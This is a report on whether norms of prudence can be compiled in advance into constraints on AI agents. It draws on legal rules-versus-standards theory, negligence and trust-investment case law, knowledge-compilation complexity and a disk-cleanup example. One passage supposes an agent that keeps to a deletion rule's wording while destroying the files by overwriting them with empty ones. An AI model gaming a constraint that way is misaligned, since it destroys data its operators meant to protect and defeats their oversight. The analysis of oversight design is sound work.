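# Can general norms of prudence be compiled into constraints on AI agents in advance?

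## Rules, standards and norms of prudence

A norm of prudence is a general standard against careless or reckless action, such as "act as a careful person would in the circumstances". Courts, employers and professional bodies have long held people to such norms, which now also bear on AI agents. These agents are software systems built around a language model that pursue a goal by running commands, editing files, sending messages and spending money. A company that deploys an agent will want it to do nothing imprudent. The company can work out beforehand what prudence requires and turn the answer into constraints, which are tests fixed before deployment that allow or block an action. Or it can leave the norm general and judge each action as the agent proposes it. Lawyers have argued for generations over much the same choice, which they call rules versus standards.

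### Rules and standards

A rule is a norm whose makers settle its content before anyone acts, so that applying it needs only findings of fact. "No more than 55 miles per hour" is a rule. A standard is a norm whose content the person applying it partly settles in the case at hand. "No excessive speed" is a standard, because somebody still has to decide whether 50 was excessive on this road, in this rain, with a school letting out. (The economic analysis of Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, turns on this difference in timing.)

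Rules and standards also give different amounts of power to the people who apply them. Schauer (1991), in *Rules and the Rule of Law*, imagines a police officer who may ticket all drivers above 55 miles per hour, and only those. She determines how fast a car was going, but has no say over what speed is unlawful or which fast drivers deserve to be let off. If she were told only to "ensure safe driving", she would have to decide what ought to happen in each case.

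Rules are generalisations that rarely fit their purpose exactly. A rule is over-inclusive when it blocks what its purpose would allow, and under-inclusive when it allows what its purpose would block. A minimum driving age of sixteen is both, since some fifteen-year-olds would drive responsibly and some adults do not. A restaurant's "No dogs allowed" rule, another of Schauer's examples, keeps out a well-behaved guide dog but, read literally, lets in bears and pigs. People who know exactly what a rule forbids can make the poor fit worse by doing harmful things that just comply with it. *Behavioral Analysis and Legal Form* (Korobkin 2000) describes a town that forbids noise above 100 decibels after ten at night, where a self-interested reveller plays his stereo at 99 decibels beside an open window, six inches from a neighbour who is trying to sleep.

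On Schauer's account, a decision-maker who always corrects such misfires by appealing to the rule's purpose has only a rule of thumb. A rule constrains people only if they follow it even where the result does not serve its purpose, a property Schauer calls entrenchment. Having a rule therefore means accepting some misfires, however well it is drafted.

Most real norms mix the two forms, and Korobkin treats rules and standards as the ends of a spectrum. A speed limit of 65 remains a rule if courts occasionally excuse a driver who was swerving to avoid another car or rushing a sick friend to hospital. If judges excuse fast drivers often and unpredictably, the limit becomes more like a standard. Standards can also become more like rules. Suppose the law requires landlords to provide "habitable" apartments, and a court holds that an apartment without heat fails the test. If the next court looks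 at the facts afresh and agrees, the norm is still a standard. If it relies on the first decision and treats any unheated apartment as uninhabitable, the standard now contains a small rule. Whether this process could continue until little of the standard is left matters for what follows.

Standards can also be over- or under-inclusive in practice, because judges and juries make mistakes, save effort and sometimes pursue their own agendas. A perfectly applied standard would avoid both faults, whereas a rule can have them as written. Korobkin adds that errors in applying a rule tend to be more obvious than errors in applying a standard, and so easier to correct on appeal.

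### The reasonable person

The best-known prudence norm is the duty in negligence law to act as a "reasonable person" would. Korobkin places it close to the pure-standard end of the spectrum between rules and standards, because it specifies no fact that automatically establishes or rules out negligence.

The classic case is *Vaughan v. Menlove*, which the English Court of Common Pleas decided in January 1837. Menlove had built a hayrick near the boundary of his land, and its condition led people to discuss whether it would catch fire. They warned him repeatedly over five weeks. His stock was insured, and when somebody advised him to take the rick down, he said "he would chance it". He cut an opening through the rick as a kind of chimney, but the hay ignited anyway, "in spite, or perhaps in consequence of this precaution", according to the case report. The fire spread through his barn and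 stables to two cottages belonging to Vaughan.

The trial judge told the jury that Menlove had to be as cautious as a prudent man would have been in the circumstances, and the jury found against him. His counsel sought a new trial, arguing that this test was too uncertain to apply and that the jury should have considered only whether Menlove had acted honestly and to the best of his own judgment. Nobody, he said, should be liable for "the misfortune of not possessing the highest order of intelligence". Chief Justice Tindal replied that counsel's test was the vague one, because a standard that followed each person's own judgment would be "as variable as the length of the foot of each individual". To the objection that the prudent man's standard was hard to apply, he answered that "a jury has always been able to say" whether there had been negligence.

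That last reply is weaker than it sounds, because the fact that juries always return an answer does not show that two juries would return the same one. But the facts of the case give the court's approach some support. A rule requiring farmers to ventilate their hayricks would have been sensible, and Menlove, who had built a chimney through his rick, might well have complied with it. He was at fault because of the whole situation: damp hay, cottages nearby, five weeks of warnings and a cheap remedy that he declined.

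The reasonable person is older than this case, to which lawyers often trace it. Simon Stern of the University of Toronto, whose chapter was announced in the blog post *Whence Cometh the Legal Notion of "The Reasonable Person"?* (2015), finds an early version in a 1703 fraud case, which used a "person of an ordinary capacity" to separate civil from criminal liability.

*The Many Faces of the Reasonable Person*, an essay in legal philosophy by Gardner, argues that the reasonable person is the justified person, meaning someone who acts, believes or fears for reasons that no stronger reasons defeat. The standard doesn't specify what those reasons are. Lawmakers use it to "pass the buck" to a juror or magistrate, who weighs the ordinary considerations directly. Gardner's case for doing so starts from the problem that rules can cover cases they shouldn't and miss cases they should. Sometimes the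 reasons at stake are so many and varied that any rule would do this badly, even with further rules for adjusting it. Gardner thinks it is then better to embed a "non-rule", such as the reasonableness standard, inside the rule.

Two features of this account matter for machines. First, the standard is what a justified person would do, which may differ from what an average person would do, since a whole trade can be careless. Gardner sides here with the American judge Learned Hand, who wrote in 1932 that reasonable prudence is usually "in fact common prudence; but strictly it is never its measure". Second, Gardner concedes that a standard with no fixed content can take on the prejudices of whoever applies it. The legal scholar Mayo Moran found that courts often excused boys who gave in to the temptation of dangerous play but seldom thought of excusing girls on the same ground.

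Gardner also concedes that a juror who decides "on the facts" still relies on generalisations, because there are no reasons without them. These generalisations do not become law for later courts to reuse, but if Gardner is right, it is fair to ask why somebody could not collect them.

### An agent and a full disk

An AI agent works in a loop. A person gives it a goal in ordinary language. The model forms a plan, which it may or may not write out, and then produces a tool call, which is a structured request to run a command, query a database or send an email. A surrounding program executes the call and returns the result to the model, which picks the next step. This repeats until the model reports that it has finished or a limit stops it. Because the model's output is only text until the program executes something, checks can be placed at several points. Developers can train the model to avoid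 certain actions. Administrators can restrict the account under which it runs. A human or machine reviewer can examine the plan, or each tool call before the program executes it. Logs allow a check afterward, which is too late if the effect is permanent. The information available differs between these points. A file permission depends on little more than the account, the file and the type of operation, while a reviewer who reads the plan at the start may learn that the agent intends to "remove stale files" before anyone, including the agent, knows which files those will be.

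Suppose a company has the norm "do nothing a careful engineer would refuse to do", and an engineer there tells an agent to free disk space on a server. The agent lists the largest directories and finds one holding 400 gigabytes of old exports, in which no file has changed for fourteen months. It proposes to delete the directory. A proposed action here means a specific step the agent has chosen but not yet carried out, together with its circumstances.

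A careful engineer could run the command on one machine and refuse to run it on another, because the risk depends on facts that the command does not contain. A tested backup may exist, or this may be the only copy of the files. A yearly audit job may read them, which the date of last change would not show. Another team may own them, or the company may have a legal duty to keep them. The time left before the disk fills also matters, since some risks are justified if the server will stop taking orders in twenty minutes but not if it has a month to spare.

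The rule "delete nothing outside the temporary directory" is over-inclusive because it blocks the removal of cached files elsewhere that any program could regenerate in minutes. It is also under-inclusive because it permits the deletion of temporary files that a running job still needs. An agent trying to free space could even comply with the rule's wording and still destroy the exports by overwriting them with empty files.

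### Prudence, luck and caution

Several things resemble prudence closely enough to cause trouble if a developer builds a check for them by mistake.

Prudence is judged by conduct, not outcome. An agent that deletes data exports without checking for a backup acts imprudently, even if a backup nobody had mentioned saves the data. Had it confirmed and tested the backup first, it would not have been imprudent, even if the backup system burned down that night and the data was lost. The law of trusts, which governs people who manage property for others, makes this distinction explicitly. The prudent investor rule is "a test of conduct and not of resulting performance" in the text that the Florida House of Representatives publishes. Under *Reviewing compliance* (1995) in the Colorado Revised Statutes, a trustee's compliance depends on the circumstances at the time of the decision and "not by hindsight".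 According to the official comment, "Trustees are not insurers." Anyone grading an agent's past actions therefore cannot treat a record of what went wrong as a record of what was imprudent.

Prudence also differs from risk aversion. According to the law firm Stimmel Law, trust law prohibited "speculative" risk-taking for more than 150 years, until the modern uniform act replaced the prohibition with a weighing of risk against return. An agent that never deletes anything will never lose a file, but the server will fill up and stop. Similarly, a careful engineer accepts some chance of harm when the precaution would cost more than it is worth, a comparison that Hand later expressed as a formula.

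Obeying an instruction is also different from acting prudently. The engineer asked for disk space, and deleting the exports would supply it. But a careful person may still want to ask a question before carrying out an instruction that is lawful, clear and sincerely meant. Nor can the agent be excused because it did its honest best. *Vaughan v. Menlove* rejected that defence, and under this norm the agent's conduct is judged against a careful engineer's.

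The Florida text contains a stronger claim, that no "specific investment or course of action is, taken alone, prudent or imprudent". This is plausible for investments, since a risky share may steady a portfolio whose other holdings move in the opposite direction. It also applies to the 400 gigabytes of exports, where what is prudent depends on what else exists. It less clearly applies to every action. Publishing the company's passwords on a public website is extremely imprudent even taken alone, and a fixed test that blocked it would rarely be wrong.

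### The thesis and three ways of applying the norm

Compiling a norm in advance means working out what it requires before any case arises and storing the result in a form that people or programs can apply without redoing the work. The thesis examined here is that norms of prudence cannot be fully compiled in this way, so someone or something must apply them to each proposed action. The strong version holds that compiling produces nothing useful, while a more modest version holds that compiled constraints may catch many imprudent actions but always leave some cases to judgment. The password example counts against the strong version.

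Nay (2023) argues in *Law Informs Code* that developers cannot write in advance "if-then" rules that "provably direct good AI behavior", just as people who sign a contract cannot foresee every contingency and legislators cannot predict every circumstance in which their statutes will apply. Rules could still be useful without provably directing good behaviour. Nay proposes drawing on legal data and methods, including the way courts apply standards, so that AI systems generalise to situations nobody has described. One can therefore accept that explicit rules will not cover every case and still hope to do most of the preparation in advance.

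This report tests the thesis on three ways of applying a prudence norm to an agent. A rule list is a set of explicit conditions under which the system allows an action, blocks it or sends it to a person for approval. An action critic is a model, trained on past cases, that scores how dangerous or improper an action is in a given situation. Plan-time review judges a proposed action or plan against the norm itself before it runs. Each can err by allowing an imprudent action (a missed danger) or blocking a prudent one (a false denial). On the company's server, the exports are lost if the danger is missed, while a false denial leaves the disk full.

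A rule list is an attempt to compile the norm in advance, while plan-time review leaves much of the work until a case arises. The critic is harder to classify because its training ends before the agent touches the server, but its score depends on the particular directory and command, and on any other information its developers let it use.

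## What it means to compile a norm in advance

Whether a company can compile its norm "do nothing a careful engineer would refuse to do" depends on what counts as settling the norm's content beforehand. For Kaplow, a norm has content in advance to the extent that somebody has already gathered and processed the information needed to decide what it requires, however it is worded. His example is a ban on "vulgar behavior", which functions as a rule, despite looking like a standard, if the people bound by it and the officials who enforce it already share an understanding of what is vulgar. Nobody then has to work out the ban's content in the case at hand.

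Conversely, a precisely worded norm can leave nearly all the work of applying it still to be done. A company could tell its agent to delete a directory only if the expected cost of losing the files is lower than the cost of storing them. The test is exact, but nobody has estimated either cost, and someone would have to do so for each directory. "Do nothing reckless" is much vaguer, yet it settles in advance whether the agent may publish the company's passwords, because almost everyone who understands the phrase would agree that it forbids this.

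Kaplow also distinguishes when a norm's content is decided from how detailed the norm is. Lawmakers can write a rule with forty exceptions, and a judge can apply a standard by looking at one or two facts. The rule "delete nothing outside the temporary directory" does badly on the company's server partly because it is so short. A longer rule, written just as early, could make exceptions for cached files and for files that a running job has open. The failures of a crude rule are therefore weak evidence that a norm is hard to compile, and a fairer test would use the best rule of manageable length.

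### Is a fixed reviewer already a compiled norm?

Suppose the company uses a language model to review the agent's proposed actions. Before deployment, its engineers freeze the model's weights (the numbers set by training), instructions and settings, and remove any randomness, so that the same input always produces the same verdict. Their choices now determine the verdict on every description of an action that the model could receive. In that sense they have compiled the norm before any case arises, and so has anyone who fixes a deterministic method of deciding. If this counts as compiling, the thesis is trivially false.

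This objection mistakes a stored procedure for a set of stored verdicts. A printed multiplication table contains answers, but a person who knows long multiplication still has to do each calculation, even though the method determines the answer to every multiplication, including those nobody has done. Kaplow's measure counts work already done, and fixing a procedure leaves the work of applying it still to do. When the agent proposes to delete 400 gigabytes of exports, the reviewer still has to process the proposal, and someone or something still has to find out whether a backup exists.

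If the right answer depended on twenty yes-or-no facts, the engineers could convert the procedure into verdicts by running the reviewer beforehand on all of the roughly one million possible cases. With a hundred such facts, there would be more than 10³⁰ cases, and no computer could store the table of verdicts. Even the smaller table would be useless until somebody established which row described the server in front of them.

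The objection has some force against a careless version of the thesis. Training a model takes months and an enormous quantity of text, whereas a single review may take seconds, so much of the processing has in effect happened early. A defender of the thesis also cannot maintain that no fixed function could give the right answers. The defender can still claim that, for some proposed actions, finding out what prudence requires takes substantial gathering or processing of information that nobody could have completed, and stored in usable form, before the agent proposed the action. This claim would be false if a list of moderate length gave the right verdict on practically every action from a few facts that a program can look up.

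An administrator can usually read a rule list to see how it applies to the exports. If the norm is stored in a model's weights instead, she can't read it and has to run the model on that case or similar ones to learn what the company has committed itself to.

### Preprocessing and compilability

Computer scientists have a theory of when work done early saves work later. In *Preprocessing of intractable problems*, Cadoli, Donini and colleagues (2002) studied problems in which one part of the input is available well before the rest and stays the same across many questions. Arteche Echeverría (2022) gives the example of a street map in *Parameterized Compilability*. A program could search the map each time it has to determine whether a route connects two places. Or it could divide the map once into connected regions and store a table of which region each place is in. It could then answer each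 later question with two look-ups, since a route exists if both places are in the same region.

Which part counts as fixed depends on the use. Chen (2015), in *Parameter Compilation*, gives the example of a small set of queries that people will put to many different databases, which makes the queries worth preparing. Similarly, a company's norm stays the same across all its servers. But the contents of one server may also stay roughly the same for a day while an agent proposes hundreds of actions there. A nightly job that recorded which directories had tested backups would preprocess the circumstances, making later reviews faster without compiling the norm.

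The formal definition treats each instance of a problem as a pair ⟨*x*, *y*⟩, in which the fixed part *x* arrives early and the varying part *y* arrives late. The problem is compilable if some function *f* turns *x* into a stored result *f*(*x*) that a fast method can always use, together with *y*, to find the answer. "Fast" means polynomial time, in which the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. Computing *f*(*x*) may take any amount of time because it happens only once, but *f*(*x*) must be at most polynomially longer than *x*. Chen adds that *f* must be computable, since nobody could use a compilation that no algorithm can produce.

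The limit on size excludes the giant table of verdicts. In *Space Efficiency of Propositional Knowledge Representation Formalisms*, Cadoli, Donini and colleagues (2011) impose a similar limit on translations between logical languages, because a look-up table would otherwise make the translation trivial. Chen proves that some problems that probably have no small compiled form become compilable once the stored result may be exponentially long. He does this by storing a 1 or a 0 for every string up to a certain length.

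Some hard problems do have a small compiled form. A knowledge base is a logical formula that records what is true in some domain. Suppose a program must decide whether a conjunction of simple facts or their denials, such as "the exports have a backup and no audit job reads them", follows from it. With thirty yes-or-no facts, there are about 200 trillion such conjunctions, but a conjunction follows from the knowledge base exactly when each of its members does. Arteche Echeverría therefore makes only sixty checks, one for each fact and one for its denial. Each check may require going through about a billion combinations of yes-or-no values, but after that the program can answer any question of this form by looking up the conjunction's members in a short table.

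If "and" is replaced with "or", the table of single facts no longer settles the question, because the knowledge base may imply that either the nightly or the weekly backup holds the exports without implying which one does. The two problems are equally hard by the ordinary measure of difficulty, but Bart Selman and Henry Kautz showed that the "or" version is not compilable unless the polynomial hierarchy collapses. This hierarchy is a series of increasingly hard classes of problems, and it collapses if its upper levels coincide. Most specialists think that is very unlikely, but it has not been ruled out, so the result depends on an unproved assumption.

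The proof puts all the difficulty into the part that arrives late. It uses one large formula containing every possible condition of a certain form on a given number of facts, each with its own on-off switch. The formula depends only on the number of facts, so it can be prepared early. Setting the switches then turns it into any particular problem of that size. Asking whether those settings lead to a contradiction amounts to asking an "or" question. If a small stored result made all such questions fast to answer, one stored result for each size would be enough to solve a famously hard family of problems quickly, and the hierarchy would collapse.

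An even simpler argument applies when the statement can be any logical formula. The knowledge base can then contain no information, which leaves the entire problem in the late statement and nothing useful to prepare. Arteche Echeverría derives from this that the general problem is not compilable unless P = NP, that is, unless every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. The norm "act as a careful person would" resembles this problem, since the norm is short and most of what decides a case arrives with the case. This is only a resemblance, however, and a company also knows much else beforehand, including its own systems, its legal duties and its past accidents.

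### Compact wording and partial compilation

Shorter wording can leave more work for the reader. Cadoli and colleagues give the example of a lunch order with either a sandwich or a salad, and either water or a coke. In ordinary logic, describing the permitted lunches takes four conditions, because the description must also rule out having both foods or both drinks. Two conditions are enough under a convention called circumscription, which treats nothing as true unless it has to be. But for formulas in general, checking whether a given choice satisfies the convention is a hard problem, and preprocessing the formula is very unlikely to make it easy.

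Many forms lie between an untouched formula and a full list of what it permits. Darwiche and Marquis (2011), in *A Knowledge Compilation Map*, compare more than a dozen by their compactness and by the questions a program can answer quickly from them. The full list is among the easiest to query and among the bulkiest. More compact forms generally allow fewer questions to be answered quickly, so Darwiche and Marquis advise choosing the most compact form that still gives quick answers to the questions one expects to ask. They add that the most powerful compiled forms are unsuitable for people to write or interpret directly. If something similar holds for norms, a rule list that administrators can read need not be the best way to store what a company has worked out, and a trained critic that nobody can read might store more of it.

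Diagnosis is closer to what a reviewer of an agent's actions has to do. A mechanic knows in advance that a dead battery stops a car from starting, but learns only later that a particular car will not start. *Compilability of Abduction* (Liberatore and Schaerf) examines whether preparing the general theory and the list of possible causes makes it easier to explain a later observation. In the worst case it does not, because deciding whether any explanation exists stays in as hard a complexity class as before. The server is a small example of this type of problem, since fourteen months without a change could mean that everyone has abandoned the exports or that they are an archive for the yearly audit. *Monotonic reductions, representative equivalence, and compilation of intractable problems* (Liberatore, 2001) gives general conditions under which a problem remains hard even after exponentially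 long preparation.

These results concern the worst case, and Liberatore and Schaerf caution that preprocessing may still help in practice. Cadoli and colleagues study preprocessing that makes the remaining problem easier, though still not fast to solve. Arteche Echeverría notes that this may be enough to let existing solvers, which handle most practical instances well, solve it. This favours the modest version of the thesis over the strong one, because preparation can be useful even when it doesn't compile a problem completely.

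None of the theorems is about prudence, and the analogy fails in several ways. The theory applies only where every pair of inputs has a definite right answer, and a vague norm may not supply one (see the argument from meaning). The theory also measures work in processing steps and assumes that the late part of the input is complete when it arrives. On the company's server the late part is incomplete, and the slowest step may be a phone call to the team that owns the exports.

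The formal definition supports the trivial-compilation objection on one point. A problem that some fast procedure already solves counts as compilable with no preparation, because *f* can leave *x* as it is. A trained reviewer with a fixed limit on its input and output answers in a limited number of steps. If it were always right when given all the relevant facts, complexity theory would give no reason to call the norm uncompilable, so the theory cannot establish the thesis by itself. Defenders of the thesis have to show either that important facts arrive late or that no prepared procedure, however fast, judges them well enough.

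### Before any case, before the act and after the act

In the usual legal distinction between rules and standards, legislators give a rule its content before people act, and courts give a standard its content afterwards. This leaves out a third option, deciding what the norm requires after someone proposes a specific act but before they carry it out. This is easy to arrange for an AI agent, because its tool calls have no effect until the surrounding program executes them.

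Courts mostly decide after the act. The jury in *Vaughan v. Menlove* considered what a prudent man would have done about the hayrick only after the cottages had burned down. A judge can sometimes forbid a threatened act by injunction, but courts normally wait for a dispute, and most careless acts never cause one. Waiting gives the parties time to collect evidence and avoids the effort of judging the many acts that turn out to be harmless. But jurors who know that the hay caught fire may find it hard to ignore that fact, and compensation does not restore a building or the only copy of a file.

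Someone who decides before any case arises can prevent harm and give clear notice, but she has to imagine the circumstances. A reviewer who waits for the proposal can see the actual directory and command, ask about the backup, and still stop the deletion. She does not know how things will turn out, but that doesn't matter when the norm applies to conduct rather than results. However, she has little time, and she may have to rely on the description given by the party who wants to act.

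Under the thesis, a reviewer's decision on a proposed act counts as applying the norm to the case, even though it comes before the act. The reviewer begins working out what prudence requires only once there is a proposal, but may use material others have already prepared, such as rules, past decisions and an inventory of the server.

### Legal clearance before the act

Several legal institutions work this way, and planning permission is perhaps the most familiar. In England, a landowner who wants to put up a building generally has to apply to the local planning authority first. The authority considers its published development plan and any other "material considerations", an open category that can include traffic, noise and loss of light to the neighbours. It may refuse, approve, or approve with conditions. National rules allow householders to build many small extensions within set dimensions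 without a full application. Much of the United States relies more on zoning codes, under which a building that satisfies the listed uses and measurements can often go ahead without discretionary approval. The two systems deal with similar conflicts between neighbours, but the English one leaves more of the decision until someone proposes a specific building.

Tax authorities, by contrast, offer clearance because taxpayers want certainty before they commit money. An American taxpayer planning an unusual transaction can ask the Internal Revenue Service for a private letter ruling, a written statement of how the law applies to the transaction. The taxpayer can generally rely on the ruling only if the request described the facts accurately and the transaction went ahead as described. An agent that reports "these files are unused" after checking only their dates would be like a taxpayer who left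 out a material fact.

Other taxpayers cannot cite a private letter ruling as precedent, so the IRS can settle one case without officially adding a rule for the next. But it also publishes a list of matters on which it ordinarily refuses to rule in advance, some of them because the answer depends too heavily on the facts. Prudence norms are supposed to need case-by-case judgment for the same reason, which makes legal clearance a less straightforward model for agents. However, IRS officials work from papers that the taxpayer sends them, while a reviewer with access to the server could check some facts itself.

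Research ethics boards come closest to applying a norm of prudence before anyone acts. Under the American federal rules for research on human subjects, a board may approve a study only if the researchers have minimised the risks and the remaining risks are reasonable in relation to the expected benefits. The rules give no formula for deciding what is reasonable. They do exempt some categories of low-risk research, so here too a list compiled in advance reduces the workload.

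Researchers must also get the board's approval again before they change a study, unless the change is necessary to remove an apparent immediate hazard to a participant. The board can suspend a study that causes unexpected serious harm. A study may run for months under one protocol, but an agent may revise its plan after almost every result, so approval of its first plan covers much less of what it later does.

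## Two legal attempts to turn prudence into rules

Judges and legislators have sometimes tried to settle in advance what a jury or a review board would otherwise decide case by case. Two long attempts in American law concerned how a careful driver acts at a railway crossing and how a careful trustee handles other people's money. In both, lawmakers eventually returned to a general standard but kept some of the rules.

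### The driver at the crossing

A train travelling at sixty miles an hour or more killed Nathan Goodman as he drove a truck towards a railway crossing in daylight, on a road he knew. He had slowed from ten or twelve miles an hour to five or six. His widow sued the railway. Her lawyers said that he could not practically see past a building 243 feet up the line until he was about twenty feet from the first rail, and that the engine was still behind the building at that point. A train at sixty miles an hour covers 243 feet in less than three seconds. The jury found for his widow.

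In *Baltimore & Ohio Railroad v. Goodman* (1927), Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote the U.S. Supreme Court opinion overturning a jury's verdict. He held that a driver who cannot otherwise be sure whether a train is dangerously near must stop and get out of his vehicle, though he will seldom have to do more than stop and look. Holmes accepted that due care is usually a question for the jury, but he thought courts should settle a clear standard "once for all". He had argued since the 1880s that judges who saw enough similar cases should turn what they learned into rules. Gardner concedes that jurors rely on generalisations anyway, and Holmes was trying to turn one into law.

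A case tested the rule seven years later. John Pokora, an ice dealer, was driving his truck across a four-track railway in Springfield, Illinois. Box cars on the nearest track, a side track, blocked his view of the main line to the north. He looked, listened, heard neither bell nor whistle, and drove on, still listening. A passenger train going 25 or 30 miles an hour hit him on the main line. The trial judge ruled that Pokora had been negligent without letting the jury decide, and an appeals court agreed, relying on Holmes's opinion.

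In *Pokora v. Wabash Railway* (1934), the U.S. Supreme Court reversed that ruling. Justice Benjamin Cardozo considered what might have happened if Pokora had got out of his truck. If he had left it on the side track, the box cars might have rolled into it. If he had left it near the kerb, his observations would have been worthless by the time he walked back, because a train at thirty miles an hour covers a quarter of a mile in thirty seconds. A train standing at the station five blocks away could have started moving while his back was turned, or an engine could have come from the other direction. He might have been safer driving straight across and paying attention.

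He also could not easily have stopped again once he was past the box cars. Only eight feet separated the side track from the main line, and both the box cars and the locomotive overhung their rails. Pokora sat perhaps five feet behind the front of his truck. A jury could therefore have found that, by the time he could see up the main line, the truck was already in the path of the train.

Cardozo accepted some rules of prudence. He thought the court had reached the right result in Goodman's case, because Goodman had eighteen feet in which the train was plainly visible and failed to look. He considered the remark about getting out unnecessary. In his view, courts could declare what prudence requires only where reasonable people could not doubt that failing to comply was negligent, and they had to take the standard from ordinary life. Hardly any driver got out to inspect the track. Cardozo warned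 against "rules artificially developed, and imposed from without", and against judging extraordinary situations by tests suited to normal ones. The court limited the Goodman decision and left Pokora's conduct to a jury.

Holmes's rule applied only when a driver could not be sure by other means, so it already contained an exception for crossings with a clear view. But it required one particular precaution, which added to the danger at some crossings. A better drafter could have added exceptions for curves, parked box cars, multiple tracks, nearby stations and traffic waiting behind. These circumstances also combine, though, and a rule that covered every combination would come close to requiring whatever precaution would help. Cardozo had no accident figures and argued from imagined cases and everyday experience, but one realistic crossing where obeying the rule could kill the driver is enough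 to show that it could not be absolute. The duty to look where looking would help survived, and it was enough to decide Goodman's case.

A rule for an AI agent could easily have the same defect. If the agent had to copy every directory elsewhere on the server as a precaution before deleting it, copying 400 gigabytes of exports would use up the remaining space on the company's nearly full disk and stop the server.

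### Lists of permitted investments

Trust law started with rules. The South Sea Bubble, a speculative boom in the shares of a British trading company, collapsed in 1720, and England's Court of Chancery responded with a list of investments it would presume proper for trustees. Statutes in England and across the United States later adopted similar "legal lists", which generally favoured government bonds and first mortgages and excluded shares. In *The Prudent Investor Rule and Market Risk*, Schanzenbach and Sitkoff (2017) explain the lists as a way of controlling an agent by limiting its powers, but they note that an agent with too few powers cannot do the useful things it was appointed to do.

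Massachusetts took a different course in *Harvard College v. Amory* (1830). A Boston merchant, John McLean, had left $50,000 in trust, with the income going to his widow and the capital afterwards to Harvard College and the Massachusetts General Hospital. The trustees bought company shares, which fell in value, and the two institutions objected. The court sided with the trustees, holding that a trustee must "observe how men of prudence, discretion and intelligence manage their ...", considering both the probable income and the probable safety of the capital. This test became known as the prudent man rule, although in the terms used here it is a standard.

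Other states were slow to follow. Peters and Richards, in *The Uniform Prudent Investor Act*, describe *King v. Talbot* (1869), in which three children sued the executor of their father's estate. New York's highest court limited trustees to government bonds and first mortgages and forbade them to buy corporate securities. Most states gave up their lists of permitted investments only in the middle of the twentieth century, after the American Bankers Association sponsored a model statute based on the Massachusetts decision.

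The courts in those states then recreated much of what the legislatures had repealed. Judges were supposed to weigh all the circumstances of each case, but they drew general rules from the facts of earlier ones, as in the example of the unheated apartment. By 1959 the *Restatement of Trusts*, an influential summary of the law by the American Law Institute, presumed whole categories of investment improper, including bonds bought at a discount, securities bought with borrowed money, and shares in any company without regular earnings and dividends that were likely to continue. Government bonds and first mortgages were ordinarily proper. In 1959, a trustee who wanted to avoid being sued would have bought much the same investments as one who worked from a legal list.

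This gives both sides of the argument about compiling norms some evidence against them. A prudence norm can become rules without anyone planning it, at least in the sense that courts end up with rules they can apply, but these rules were poor. According to a summary by the Uniform Law Commissioners, who draft model laws for the states, inflation did the most damage, because a trust that held only fixed-interest bonds could keep its nominal value while losing much of its purchasing power. Treasury bonds had also become more volatile as interest rates moved. The summary supported a bill sponsored by the Alaskan legislator Ryan (1998), who objected in *Sponsor Statement for House Bill 321* to "generic investment rules treating all trusts as the same".

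Trustees had little reason to resist the rules. A beneficiary could rarely sue over a portfolio that was too cautious, but a judge might treat a loss on shares as proof of speculation. In a 1931 New Jersey case, for example, a judge blamed executors for not selling shares in August 1929, saying it had been "common knowledge" that a crash was almost sure to occur. Schanzenbach and Sitkoff (2010), in *The Prudent Investor Rule and Trust Asset Allocation*, point out that if everybody had known this, the crash would have started in August instead of October. Courts also examined each investment separately. A trustee who spread the money across twenty companies could be liable for the one that failed, even if the portfolio as a whole did well, so the law discouraged diversification, the most effective protection against loss.

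### The return to a standard

The Uniform Prudent Investor Act of 1994 abolished the banned categories. By 2006 every state had adopted it or a statute to similar effect. The act's first main change was to require courts to judge each investment as part of the whole portfolio and of a strategy suited to the particular trust. Schanzenbach and Sitkoff illustrate this with shares in a company that makes suntan lotion. They add little risk to a portfolio that also contains a maker of rain umbrellas, because one company tends to do well when the other does badly. Beside a maker of beach umbrellas they are a much worse choice, although nothing about the suntan lotion company has changed. No list of approved companies could capture this, because prudence here is a property of the combination. (An agent's single step can similarly depend on the plan it belongs to.)

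The second change was the test of conduct described earlier, which excludes hindsight and so rules out the reasoning in the New Jersey case. The test also makes the trustee's information important, and the text that the Wisconsin Legislature adopted requires a trustee to make a reasonable effort to verify the relevant facts. A trustee who never asked whether the widow had another income could not defend a risky portfolio by saying he had not known she depended on the trust.

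The reformers kept some of the structure. The Wisconsin version lists eight circumstances to consider if they are relevant, including inflation, taxes, the need for ready cash and the beneficiaries' other resources, but it does not say how much weight to give each. It also requires trustees to diversify unless they reasonably determine that special circumstances make it better not to. This is a presumptive rule, meaning one that applies unless there is a strong enough reason in the case to set it aside.

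Professional trustees added their own rules. A bank normally writes an investment policy statement for each trust that sets a target range for each type of asset's share of the money, and it buys or sells when the portfolio drifts outside those ranges. The federal regulator of national banks treats the absence of such a statement as a sign of imprudence. So trustees still do a good deal of compiling under the new law, but they do it for one trust at a time, after learning who the beneficiaries are and what they need. A company could do the same for an AI agent by writing rules for a single server once it knew what was stored there.

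### What happened to the portfolios

Schanzenbach and Sitkoff examined whether the change in the law affected what trustees did, using banks' reports to federal authorities about the trusts they manage. Between 1986 and 1997, 35 states adopted the new standard in different years, so the researchers could compare holdings before and after. They reported in 2010 that trustees held about 1.5 to 4.5 percentage points more of their assets in shares after a state's reform, mostly in place of investments considered safe under the old law. The reform accounted for roughly 10 to 30 per cent of the total increase in shareholdings over the period. Rising share prices seem to account for much of the rest.

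The old categories therefore restrained trustees, but not dramatically. Surveys found that people setting up trusts often opted out of the prudent man rule, and some scholars thought this was why the rule lasted so long.

Holding more shares did not necessarily make trustees more prudent. After two severe stock market falls within a decade, Sterk argued in *Rethinking Trust Law Reform* (2010) that the vague standard had encouraged trustees to take too much risk and gave beneficiaries little protection. Sterk proposed a partial return to rules through "safe harbors", investment choices that the law would accept in advance.

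Schanzenbach and Sitkoff answered in 2017 with two further tests. They first asked whether trustees had taken more risk where the trust could bear it. A large trust can usually absorb a bad year more easily than a small one, so they used the average size of a bank's trust accounts as a rough measure of risk tolerance. Shareholdings rose mainly at banks between the 25th and 90th percentiles of account size. Banks with the smallest accounts did not increase their holdings, probably because their trusts needed cautious investments under either law.

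They then looked for signs that trustees were managing the added risk. Although the trusts held more of their money in shares, their value did not follow the stock market more closely from one year-end to the next. It did follow the market more closely from January to September. Over full years, it became less sensitive to the market when the market rose but remained sensitive when it fell. This suggests that trustees sold some shares after gains to return to their targets. They may have rebalanced less in falling markets because they needed cash to pay beneficiaries.

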